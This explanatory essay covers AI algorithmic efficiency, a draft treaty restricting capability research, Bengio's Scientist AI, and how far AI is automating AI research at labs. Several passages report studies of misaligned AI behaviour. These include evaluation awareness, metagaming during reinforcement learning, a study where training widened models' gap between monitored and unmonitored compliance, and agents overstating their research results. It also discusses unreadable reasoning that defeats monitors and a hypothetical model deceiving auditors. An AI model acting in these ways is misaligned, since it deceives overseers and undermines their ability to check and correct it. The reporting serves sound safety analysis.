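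The leaders are also spending more. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computation and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. The leaders may also keep their best methods secret, whereas in the basic model everyone has equal access to improvements. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026), a paper on how smaller developers catch up, accepts that secret methods could slow catching up considerably, but argues that smaller developers still do so in the long run if the field shares at least some of its progress. An efficiency gain therefore raises what the leader can reach whether or not it is published, but it widens access mainly when it is published.

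How much the leader's advantage protects people depends on the capability. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget barely improves them. Pilz and colleagues hope that leaders can use stronger models defensively, for instance to repair software flaws before attackers exploit them with weaker models. They are less hopeful about biology, where a defender with a much better model might still lose. In that case the access effect is the greater danger, and a cheaper way to train last year's models could do more harm than a slightly better model at the frontier.

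### Gains that only large runs can use

The sixfold estimate assumes that new methods help small training runs as much as large ones. Gundlach and colleagues tested that assumption. An earlier study had found that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and Gundlach's team wanted to know which inventions were responsible.

In one study, researchers started with a small transformer, replaced one modern component at a time with an older one, and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss. Most components made less than a twofold difference. Even with estimates from other studies for what the researchers couldn't test, the total efficiency gain at small scale was below 100-fold.

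They then trained transformers and LSTMs of increasing size, up to 29 million parameters. The transformer's advantage grew with the amount of training, from 7.9-fold at an easy target to 29-fold at a harder one. If the trend continues to the typical training budgets of 2023, the advantage reaches 352-fold. The Chinchilla rule adds another 3.7-fold at that size, and smaller improvements bring the total to about 3,360-fold. The transformer and the Chinchilla rule together account for 88% of that progress on a logarithmic scale.

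The extrapolation is long, since models with 29 million connections are tiny by current standards, and small errors in the measured trend would change the 352 figure substantially. But the two changes still account for most of the total when Gundlach and colleagues vary the gap between the two trends by 25% either way. The tests only cover methods up to 2023, so they leave out reinforcement learning and reasoning models.

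If the result is right, "efficiency research" is too broad a category to rank. Most of it yields small gains, but a few changes yield enormous ones, mainly for developers with large budgets. Those changes are hard to identify in advance because a method that greatly improves large models might even make a small one worse.

Scale also complicates the measurements. Gundlach and colleagues treat mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain over ordinary transformers. If developers train ever larger transformers that all use it, and invent nothing new, efficiency still appears to grow by 63% a year compared with LSTMs, because the transformer's advantage over LSTMs increases with size. There is no growth when the comparison is with ordinary transformers.

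Davidson thinks companies mostly avoid this problem because they probably measure their progress every few months, against recent methods. Even over a full year, the overestimate can be modest. In his hypothetical example, a company's new methods need 3 × 10²⁵ operations for a result that would have taken the previous year's methods 10²⁶, an apparent gain of 3.3-fold. If the company tests both at the previous year's scale of 10²⁵ operations, the gain is 2.5-fold.

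It is also uncertain why gains depend on scale. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), a paper on AI that improves AI, suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. If computation stopped growing, they might look for methods that work at a fixed size. Past experience would then make efficiency research seem more dependent on ever larger computers than it is.

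### Short-lived gains and cheaper safety research

Expert 6 discounts improvements that depend on the quirks of today's chips. Some methods save time and energy without reducing the number of operations, for example by moving numbers in and out of a chip's memory less often. These methods may need rewriting for the next chip, and most AI chips are in use for only a few years. Gains from less precise arithmetic will also run out. Going from 32 bits to 8 halves the number of bits twice, and it can be halved only three more times before reaching a single bit.

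But a short-lived gain can still matter if general AI is close. A trick that cuts computation by a tenth but stops working after three years still has its full effect on a model trained in the second year. Whether a gain outlives current hardware therefore matters much less to someone who expects general AI in 2028 than to someone who expects it in 2045.

Cheaper models help safety researchers as well. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 75% on a test of graduate-level science in January 2025, at about $0.30 a question. By mid-2026 a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, did roughly as well for $0.0004 a question. A safety experiment that puts 100,000 such questions to a model would cost $30,000 with o3 and $40 with GPT-5.6 Luna, so a university group that could once afford a single run can now afford hundreds.

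Cheaper training helps safety research most on questions that researchers can study using models about as capable as last year's. It helps less with problems that appear only in the newest models, because those models are expensive and companies control access to them. Lower costs also help everyone else, including people who want to automate fraud. Cheaper safety experiments are a good reason to welcome lower prices for existing models, but a weaker reason to welcome a method that makes the next frontier model stronger.

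### Why a limit on computation needs a research ban

The strictest proposal for dealing with efficiency research comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that misaligned AI could cause human extinction. Its technical governance team drafted a treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition to prevent superintelligence until somebody can build it safely (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

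The draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ need approval and monitoring. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, has to be in a monitored facility.

These limits would weaken every year if research continued. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today could be trained within the 10²⁴ limit in a little over four years. At sixfold a year, it would take about two and a half years. Inspectors would have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of chips, and eventually home computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable, even if it were possible.

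They also worry that progress sometimes comes in jumps and that regulators might have little warning of the next one. The transformer was one such jump, worth about two years of ordinary progress by the older estimate. Another worry is that an approach other than deep learning, the training of large neural networks, might need so little computation that limits on chips would be useless. They see room for large improvements because people learn from far less data than current models do.

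The findings on scale weaken this argument only slightly. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that limits on computation could slow algorithmic progress, since the biggest gains need big runs. But their estimate of the 3,360-fold gain is for runs of about 10²² operations, and the treaty would allow runs almost 80 times that size. A developer under the limit could therefore use most of the known improvements. Researchers who could no longer count on larger runs would also have more reason to look for methods that don't need them.

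Article VIII of the draft restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence) or make the treaty harder to verify. It names four kinds. The first is better training methods for general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or dramatically cut the computation required. The second is training spread across many locations or designed to stay under the limits on computation. The other two are better ways to manufacture AI chips and better chip designs. More efficient chips use less electricity for the same work, which would make a data centre easier to hide.

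Under the draft, an international body would sort restricted research into "controlled" work, which it would monitor, and "banned". Governments would have to prevent banned research on their territory, and could not fund, host, teach or publish it. The draft permits and encourages research on specific applications, such as drug discovery, climate models and robots for particular tasks, as long as it doesn't advance general abilities.

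According to the notes, the ban covers pre-training, post-training and the methods a model uses to answer questions, which makes it much broader than Expert 6's category. Expert 6 regards some post-training as fairly safe because it barely improves a model's understanding, whereas Scher and colleagues want to stop any method that makes models significantly more capable with the same computation. Article VIII doesn't mention data by name. If Patel and Han are right that data has contributed more than model design, the ban's effect would depend heavily on whether the international body counted a better way to filter text as a better training method.

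### Enforcement and scientific freedom

Scher and colleagues argue that governments could enforce a ban on this research, even though ideas are harder to track than chips, because few people are able to do the most important work. They estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 researchers, and that perhaps a few hundred of them are critical to the most advanced models. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and offer whistleblowers money and asylum. Inspectors would also check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of banned research. Scher and colleagues expect that most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so ending the funding and publication of such work would achieve a lot by itself.

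This reply is convincing for large projects. It is much less convincing for a new kind of AI, which Scher and colleagues admit a few researchers might be able to develop on common hardware. The ban is therefore weakest against one of the three dangers they use to justify it.

AI research by AI systems creates another gap, because keeping track of 5,000 people is less reassuring if a small team can direct thousands of AI agents. The 2025 draft said that existing models probably couldn't do much to advance superintelligence by themselves, but warned that monitoring would get harder as models improved. Cotra reads the evidence from Anthropic as showing that AI has at least doubled the company's rate of progress, which suggests that this has already happened.

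The second objection is that governments shouldn't forbid research. Scher and colleagues agree that doing so is "normally a bad idea". They say their claim is mainly descriptive: limits on computation alone won't prevent superintelligence, because better algorithms can keep raising capabilities. They want the restrictions to be as narrow as possible, and offer several precedents. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private citizen discovered it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government forbid inventors to publish or use their inventions. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists themselves agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA.

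Governments have restricted research before, but the precedents don't show that such restrictions are lawful or lasting. In 1979 the US government tried to stop a magazine from revealing how a hydrogen bomb works, then dropped the case, so the Supreme Court never decided whether secrecy by default violates freedom of speech. American export rules held back the private use of cryptography only until 1996. Asilomar was voluntary, and it concerned a young field without trillion-dollar companies.

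Critics also fear that a system for tracking chips and questioning scientists would serve authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues concede that governments could abuse it, and suggest multilateral controls, narrow legal powers and transparency. They consider the alternative worse, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company could give one to ten people unrivalled power. That answers critics who already expect superintelligence soon. Others have a further reason to object, because the international body could change the definition of restricted research, and a scientist who starts a permitted project has no guarantee that it will stay permitted.

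## Is it riskier to improve understanding or agency?

Expert 6 worries about cheaper training mainly when it produces large models that understand the world. This worry rests on the assumption that understanding makes a misaligned system dangerous. Other researchers, most prominently Yoshua Bengio, think the danger comes from agency, a system's tendency and ability to pursue goals by acting over many steps. Pre-training research deserves the most suspicion if understanding is the problem, but if the problem is agency, developers could keep improving a system's understanding as long as they never gave it goals of its own.

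### Two things called world modelling

A world model is a system's internal representation of how the world works, which it uses to predict what happens next. People use the term for two different lines of research.

A language model acquires its world model as a by-product of pre-training. Representing what two colleagues each know and want helps it predict the next line of their quarrel, and representing how chemicals react helps it predict the next line of a chemistry paper. The resulting knowledge covers almost everything that people write about, and this is the understanding that concerns Expert 6.

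Other researchers build systems specifically to simulate an environment. A leading example is Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025. A user types a description, such as a mountain village in the rain, and Genie 3 generates a scene the user can walk around. It produces 24 frames a second, each based on the earlier frames and the user's movements. At launch, the scenes stayed consistent for a few minutes, and the user could change the weather or add an object by typing another instruction.

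Expert 6's concern applies less to simulators than to language models, because a system can learn to predict how a street looks after a left turn without learning how to mislead an auditor. But simulators can contribute to agency. DeepMind placed one of its agents in scenes generated by Genie 3 and gave it goals to reach. An unlimited supply of practice environments could make it much easier to train agents that act in the physical world.

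### Why understanding might drive misalignment risk

In the 80,000 Hours survey, Expert 6 doesn't explain why understanding would drive misalignment risk. The usual argument is that a system needs to understand its situation before it can deceive people or plan around them.

Suppose a company trains a model to keep its accounts, and the training accidentally teaches it to make the figures look good rather than accurate. If the model knows little about auditing, it will falsify entries clumsily and an accountant will notice. If it knows which entries auditors usually sample and what explanations they accept, it can falsify other entries and explain away any discrepancies. Both models have the same faulty aim, but the better-informed one is much harder to catch.

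Understanding also helps a model foresee harm and avoid accidents caused by ignorance. A model that knows how two medicines interact can warn a doctor against prescribing them together, and one that knows how a database works is less likely to delete it by mistake. But the same knowledge gives the model more power to influence the world, including in ways its developers don't want, so bad aims become more dangerous. Anyone who ranks better understanding as a major risk must therefore expect bad aims to do more damage than ignorance. That is plausible for very capable systems but much less so for a model that mostly makes honest mistakes.

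### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that understanding can be safe if developers separate it from agency. According to the paper, an AI system needs three properties to escape human control: intelligence, which includes knowledge and reasoning; affordances, the range of actions open to the system; and goal-directedness, a preference for some outcomes over others. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A program that estimates whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog has no such preference, unless its developers give one answer extra weight.

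Scientist AI is a proposed system that would be highly intelligent but have no goals and very few ways to act. Its world model would generate theories that could explain the available observations, and its "inference machine" would use those theories to estimate the probability that an answer to a question is true.

Scientist AI considers many theories at once instead of choosing the best one. Suppose that one theory about a new chemical has a 90% chance of being right and implies no danger, while another has a 10% chance and implies an 80% risk of an explosion. Someone who relied only on the more likely theory would call the chemical safe. Scientist AI would weight each theory's risk by its probability and report a total risk of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%.

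If a website states that a medicine works, an ordinary language model learns to produce similar sentences. Scientist AI would instead record that the website made the claim, and separately estimate whether it is true. Bengio and his co-authors hope this will let the system learn about liars and schemers without imitating them.

Third, Scientist AI's training would never reward a prediction for its effects on the world. A forecaster rewarded for accuracy after the event could learn to make self-fulfilling forecasts, such as starting a bank run by predicting one. Scientist AI would instead learn from a fixed set of data. It would keep no memory between questions, and users could ask it to predict what would happen in a world where it didn't exist.

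If this works, Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make the system safer, because its estimates would come closer to the one correct probability for each question. Training efficiency would then be good for this kind of system, which is almost the reverse of Expert 6's ranking.

Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero to build it. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, LawZero started in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. LawZero (2026) announced in September that Canada and Germany had committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars more.

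### Turning a predictor into an agent

The obvious objection is that people can easily turn a good predictor into an agent. A user could ask which of twenty emails is most likely to win a contract, send that one, enter the reply, and ask what to send next. A short program could automate this. Together, the program and the predictor would pursue a goal, even though the predictor itself would still have none.

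Bengio and colleagues describe this problem and propose using another copy of Scientist AI as a guardrail, which would estimate the probability that an answer will cause harm and block the answer if that probability is too high. They add that the guardrail has to be at least as capable as the system it checks, and that technical measures won't suffice without laws and international treaties.

The guardrail works only while people leave it in place. A government or criminal group with its own copy of the predictor could remove it and build an agent around a very knowledgeable system. The reply is therefore better against accidents than against misuse. Still, somebody has to decide to turn a predictor without goals into an agent, and developers lose that choice if training has already produced hidden goals.

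Bengio now intends to build the agent himself. In April 2026 he told the podcast host Rob Wiblin that the world is demanding agents, and that his earlier presentations had overemphasized systems without agency. His new plan is to use the predictor to estimate how likely each possible action is to achieve both the user's goal and a safety goal, then choose actions based on those estimates. He thinks this agent can keep the predictor's safety guarantees. If so, the important distinction would be between goals that developers write down and can inspect, and goals that training creates unnoticed.

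Critics also doubt that the predictor would stay free of goals. *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a forum post, says that enough intelligence can lead trivially to both goals and ways to act, although it supports the guardrail. It is also unclear where prediction ends and action begins. A program that rates chess moves is a classifier, but it becomes a chess player if someone always plays the move it rates highest.

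Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, answer the worry about hidden goals with a mathematical argument. They consider harms that the predictor could cause only by underestimating danger on many questions in a coordinated way. Very few of the possible predictors would do this by chance, and training gives no direct reward for it. They prove, under stated assumptions, that

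*probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R*

where *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any level of training error, before training favours some predictors over others, and *C* is the most that training can multiply that share. For example, if one predictor in a million is dangerous and training can make them at most 100 times more common, the probability is no more than one in 10,000.

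The conclusion depends on both numbers being small. Bengio and his co-authors give reasons to expect this but no measurements, and they haven't yet specified a complete method for separating facts from claims in the training data. The proof also doesn't cover misuse, honest mistakes, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. The proof makes the idea of understanding without hidden goals more credible, but it doesn't establish that Bengio's planned agent would be safe.

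The design may also be too expensive or too late. Agency is useful for many tasks, so a system without it may need more computation to reach the same ability. Bengio, however, thinks Scientist AI could be more capable than current models because it learns what is true. When Wiblin asked why the leading companies weren't investing in it, Bengio answered that they didn't really understand the idea, partly because he hadn't published the mathematics, and that competition kept them focused on small improvements to their current methods. A version comparable to the leading models would cost billions of dollars, far more than LawZero has.

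### Training on checkable tasks

Expert 6 wrote when developers mostly used post-training to make models follow instructions and behave well. That changed in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model. Developers train reasoning models on problems whose answers a program can check. Nobody has to show the model how to solve them. It makes several attempts at each one, writing out its working, and the training algorithm makes the approaches that led to correct answers more likely.

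In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026), Bengio divides current reinforcement learning into three kinds. Reasoning training works as just described. Agentic training rewards a model for completing tasks by using software tools or interacting with people. Alignment training rewards behaviour that human raters approve of. Expert 6's example of post-training that adds usefulness without much understanding was alignment training, so it isn't clear that the same is true of reasoning and agentic training.

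It does seem to apply in one respect. OpenAI's o3 far outperforms GPT-4o at a similar pre-training loss, which suggests that the extra ability didn't come from a much better model of the world. Marking a long answer right or wrong only at the end would also be a slow way to teach chemistry or history, because it gives the model very little information, whereas pre-training corrects the model at every word.

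Much of the gain instead comes from making better use of what the model already knows. In the chart OpenAI published with o1, using 100 times as much computation for reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%. Letting the model use 100 times as much computation to think about its answers raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Reinforcement learning matters for the second result too, because it teaches the model to use the extra time productively.

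*SETA* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to control a computer by typing commands, rewarding it for completing tasks. The original model tended to type commands immediately and repeat its errors. After training, it reasoned about the situation first. On a task that involved setting up a web server's request log, the trained model succeeded completely, while the original failed even in a mode where it wrote 11 times as much. The trained model noticed, for example, that a command it needed wasn't installed, and changed its approach. This was a single task, but the improvement didn't come from writing more.

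Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes existing ones reliable. *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) cites papers on both sides. One describes the training as an echo chamber that amplifies behaviour learned in pre-training. Another argues that long training expands what a model can reason about, and a third argues that models acquire new skills by combining old ones. The difference may not matter much for judging risk. A model that goes from finding a software flaw once in 1,000 attempts to finding it nearly every time has become much more dangerous, whether or not the ability is new.

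The claim about understanding has therefore held up better than the conclusion that post-training is fairly safe. Training on checkable tasks seems to add few facts about the world, but it adds planning, persistence and the ability to recover from errors, which are parts of agency. How much agency it adds probably depends on what developers reward. A mathematics problem with an answer key involves only the model's own text, while a software project involves hundreds of actions and their results. If developers rewarded a model for raising a company's share price over several years, it would have to learn to influence customers, rivals and regulators. Research that moves training towards long tasks in the outside world therefore deserves more suspicion than research that makes models better at algebra.

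Bengio thinks models get goals from pre-training as well as from reinforcement learning. People with goals wrote the text that models imitate in pre-training, so he thinks models pick up some of those goals, including self-preservation. If he is right, the understanding in today's language models is already mixed with some agency, which is why LawZero wants to change pre-training as well.

### Where does awareness of being tested come from?

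A model that can tell when it is being tested could behave well during the test and badly afterwards. This awareness supports Expert 6's concern about understanding if it comes mostly from general knowledge, and the concern about agency if it comes mostly from training on tasks.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) looked for evaluation awareness in six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. The researchers first compared each model's internal activity when a prompt said it was talking to a real user and when the prompt said it was talking to an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the same difference in activity could separate ordinary user chats from questions in an honesty test. At the best layer, every model scored above 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

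They also tested two sizes of the Olmo 3 model at successive stages of training. Another AI model read 3,000 answers from each and marked any sign that Olmo thought it was being tested.

| Stage of training | Answers with any sign of awareness, 7 billion parameters | Answers with any sign of awareness, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| After training on example answers | 3.7% | 3.4% |
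| After training on preferences | 2.5% | 3.8% |
| After training to reason | 3.2% | 6.1% |

The internal difference was present after pre-training and became clearer after training on example answers, before any training to reason. That last stage noticeably raised the rate only in the larger model, perhaps partly because reasoning models write more and so have more chances to mention a test. Most of the signs were weak or ambiguous. User chats and test questions also differ in style and subject, so a model might distinguish them internally without representing anything about being tested.

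Studies conflict on whether evaluation awareness increases with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) found a regular increase across 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, but left out the Qwen family because its results looked anomalous. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) found no steady trend in Qwen 2.5, where the score was 0.71 for the smallest model, 0.79 at 3 billion parameters, 0.69 at 7 billion and 0.73 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 at 2 billion to 0.59 at 27 billion. Larger models usually know more, so general knowledge doesn't reliably increase evaluation awareness, at least in a form that these simple measurements can detect.

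The evidence about reinforcement learning comes from more capable models. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment site, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) report that "metagaming" increased during some of the reinforcement learning that gave o3 and later models their capabilities. Metagaming is reasoning about how a task is graded or overseen instead of about the task itself. The increase appeared in safety tests, capability tests and games.

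Models can metagame, or reason about the grader, without cheating. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a critical post, quotes Schoen and Nitishinskaya as saying that metagaming does no harm in itself and that successful cheating in the training environments remained very rare. The post also questions their transcripts, one of which shows a version of o3 answering a question from the Situational Awareness Dataset. That dataset tests what models know about themselves and their circumstances, so some metagaming there is unsurprising. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) similarly finds that metagaming rose across successive versions of o3, but that these versions rarely both recognised a test of their preferences and then explicitly chose against what the grader wanted. GPT-5.5 did so markedly more often, though only when the information about the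 grader was in the user's message.

In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) gave a model certain goals and beliefs, then trained it with reinforcement learning. The training widened the gap between how often the model obeyed a company policy when monitored and when unmonitored, from 1–18 percentage points to 43–95 across three settings. It mostly had no such effect on a control model without those goals and beliefs, so the training amplified a tendency that the first model already had. The danger of a reinforcement learning method therefore depends partly on the model it starts from, and a method that looks harmless on one model could make another more deceptive.

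### Reasoning that people can't read

Some people who worry about AI also oppose research into AI reasoning that people can't read, even if it wouldn't bring general AI any sooner. Current reasoning models write most of their reasoning in ordinary language, which developers can search for signs of cheating or deception. A model could instead carry out the intermediate steps as long lists of numbers, or gradually drift into a private shorthand. Even if such a model were no more capable than its predecessor and cost the same to train, developers would lose one of their few ways to see what it was planning.

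How much they would lose depends on how accurately the written reasoning reflects the model's actual reasoning. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relationship, prompt by prompt, between test awareness measured inside the models and what the models wrote. Developers who rely on the text alone could therefore miss a lot. But an incomplete record can still be useful. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could study metagaming directly only because the models wrote it down.

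Scientist AI, by contrast, would have to explain its harder predictions as a series of plain statements and estimate the probability that each one was true. Bengio and colleagues concede that the network could still hold beliefs that never appear in those statements.

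## How dangerous is research that automates AI research?

Training on long tasks produces better agents, and AI companies use those agents to build their next models. Research that makes agents better at this work could therefore matter more than any single gain in efficiency. A training method that gives 10% more effective compute brings general AI forward once, by about 11 days. By contrast, if general AI is three years away, a research agent that makes all AI progress 10% faster from now on would bring it forward by about 100 days, and by more if the faster progress leads to better research agents.

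### The feedback loop

Researchers use a model to write code, run experiments and analyse the results, which helps them find better training methods sooner. They then use those methods to train a stronger model, which helps them more, so the next round takes less time. If AI systems eventually do all of this without people, the process is called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

When AI automates AI research, progress can speed up or slow down, depending on how quickly further improvements get harder to find. Researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. Suppose AI already does all the research, its ability doubles in the first 12 months, and each doubling lets it work twice as fast. If each doubling takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, the next one takes 12 × 1.5 / 2 = 9 months, and the one after that takes less than 7. If each takes three times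 as much work as the last, the next two take 18 and 27 months, so progress slows even though the AI keeps getting better at research.

Researchers also need computation to test their ideas. Cotra uses a simple model in which labour and computation for experiments matter equally:

*research speed = √(labour × computation for experiments)*

With a fixed number of chips, twice the labour makes research only 1.41 times as fast. That changes the imaginary doublings a lot:

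| Work for each doubling, compared with the last | Months for the first three doublings if only labour matters | Months if computation matters equally and stays fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | 12, 7.2, 4.3 | 12, 10.2, 8.6 |
| 1.5 times | 12, 9, 6.8 | 12, 12.7, 13.5 |
| 3 times | 12, 18, 27 | 12, 25.5, 54 |

In the middle row, the shortage of computation is enough to make progress gradually slow down instead of accelerating. More chips would reverse that. Better algorithmic efficiency might too, because each experiment would need less computation, although some methods prove useful only in large runs. Ho and Whitfill, of Epoch AI, argue that the data and assumptions behind this debate are shakier than most people realise, and that new experiments are the best way to improve them.

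### Why it might be the most worrying ability

In a note on proposals for an international AI project, Forethought argues that the most worrying capability is the ability to do AI research, including machine-learning engineering and chip design. It expects progress to become extremely fast once AI can fully automate that research. Developers would move quickly from systems that are easy to control to a superintelligence that might be very difficult to control. Governments would have to deal with many other new technologies at the same time. A small lead could also become a decisive advantage, because a few months' lead would equal years of progress at today's pace.

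Unlike most arguments about dangerous abilities, this one applies even to a perfectly obedient automated researcher, which would still cut the time available for safety work and give its owner great power. But the argument requires the loop to speed up. If the bottom row of the table is closer to the truth, the ability to do AI research may be no more worrying than the ability to design pathogens, which Forethought also wants to restrict. Partial automation is also less dangerous, as long as people still choose the experiments and so limit the pace.

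### What the companies report

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference software, which runs a finished model.

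An earlier post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026), describes how the company measured agents' success up to July on tasks researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI grouped the tasks by how long a person would need. OpenAI excluded tasks with uncertain outcomes, which may well include much of the open-ended work. Researchers also choose which tasks to delegate, and presumably avoid those they expect an agent to fail. Even so, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour group needed at least one human intervention.

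The same post reports that by mid-August agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. That figure counts running time, which can include hours when an agent produces nothing useful.

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so it depends on what they count as leading. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd, who extends the trend and projects that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. This projection assumes that the remaining work is no harder to automate than the first quarter, which would be false if agents take over the easiest work first.

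METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the combined effect of all this help. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation and staffing. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did from March 2024 until then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the benchmarks give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4.

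According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR's staff are confident that faster growth in training computation doesn't explain the change. They tentatively credit AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. Outsiders can't check this, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

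Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, calculates how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be working to produce such a result. With the growth rates used earlier (4.1-fold a year for computation and sixfold for algorithmic efficiency), the calculation is roughly as follows. To double the growth of effective compute while computation keeps growing at the same rate, efficiency has to improve 2.8 times as fast (2 + ln(4.1) / ln(6)). If labour and experiments matter equally, that takes 2.8² ≈ 8 times as much labour. Cotra's own range is 4 to 9, and she raises it to perhaps 10 because the easiest ideas have already been found.

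Anthropic's staff informally report a similar speed-up, about 12-fold, but people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. METR's (2026) review of the company's February risk report had already found that an earlier staff survey provided little evidence, partly for that reason and partly because of the survey's sample size and framing.

Anthropic's safety policy defines progress as dramatically accelerated if it is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. The company has told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR finds it plausible that the company's models of 15 July had crossed a separate early-warning threshold, but agrees that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

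### What happens when agents work alone

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked researchers who wrote those papers to grade the results. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs from a model's training data. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 for model use, and separate credit for experiments on rented chips.

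The agents did all the engineering, including debugging machines and running hundreds of experiments. This surprised the collaborators, most of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The agents' first hypotheses also resembled the human authors' early ideas. But the authors gave the agents' finished papers scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents abandoned promising ideas after small, weak experiments, and both finished having spent less than half of their model budget. They asked AI reviewers for criticism, some of which matched what the human experts later wrote, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats instead of changing the research. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software failed in similar ways.

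Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested two models on a narrower task, inventing a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already knew about the method, so their scores are weaker evidence that they can invent one.

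Two papers and one training method are a very small sample. The graders in the first test knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. The failures are still hard to dismiss, because the agents' own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance either.

### Why the results conflict

The company figures mostly describe agents working with people. A researcher chooses a question, divides it into tasks, gives some to agents and notices when an answer looks wrong. In the outside tests, the agent has to do those things itself and does them badly, so a company could double its pace with agents that would fail both tests.

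The tests also used publicly available models, whereas METR's estimate includes unreleased ones. Standard tests can't settle the matter because models keep reaching near-maximum scores on them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, on which success rose from roughly 20% in 2024 to near the maximum 15 months later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant abilities are getting harder to measure as they improve.

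The two sets of results are still in some tension. If choosing questions and interpreting evidence takes a fifth of a researcher's time, and AI doesn't speed that part up, the total speed-up can't exceed fivefold, however fast the rest becomes. Cotra's tenfold estimate therefore implies that AI also helps with judgement, or that researchers have found ways to need less of it. For instance, they might try 20 quick variations instead of thinking hard about which one to try.

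Kwa, of METR, draws a similar inference from Anthropic's code output, which had risen about eightfold by the second quarter of 2026, though not all of Kwa's colleagues agree. If coding took half of researchers' time and the other half were a strict bottleneck, useful code output could at most double, so either the bottleneck isn't strict or much of the extra code is worth very little. One reader's experience supports the second explanation. AI lets the reader's team test more product ideas, but they find good ones about as often as before.

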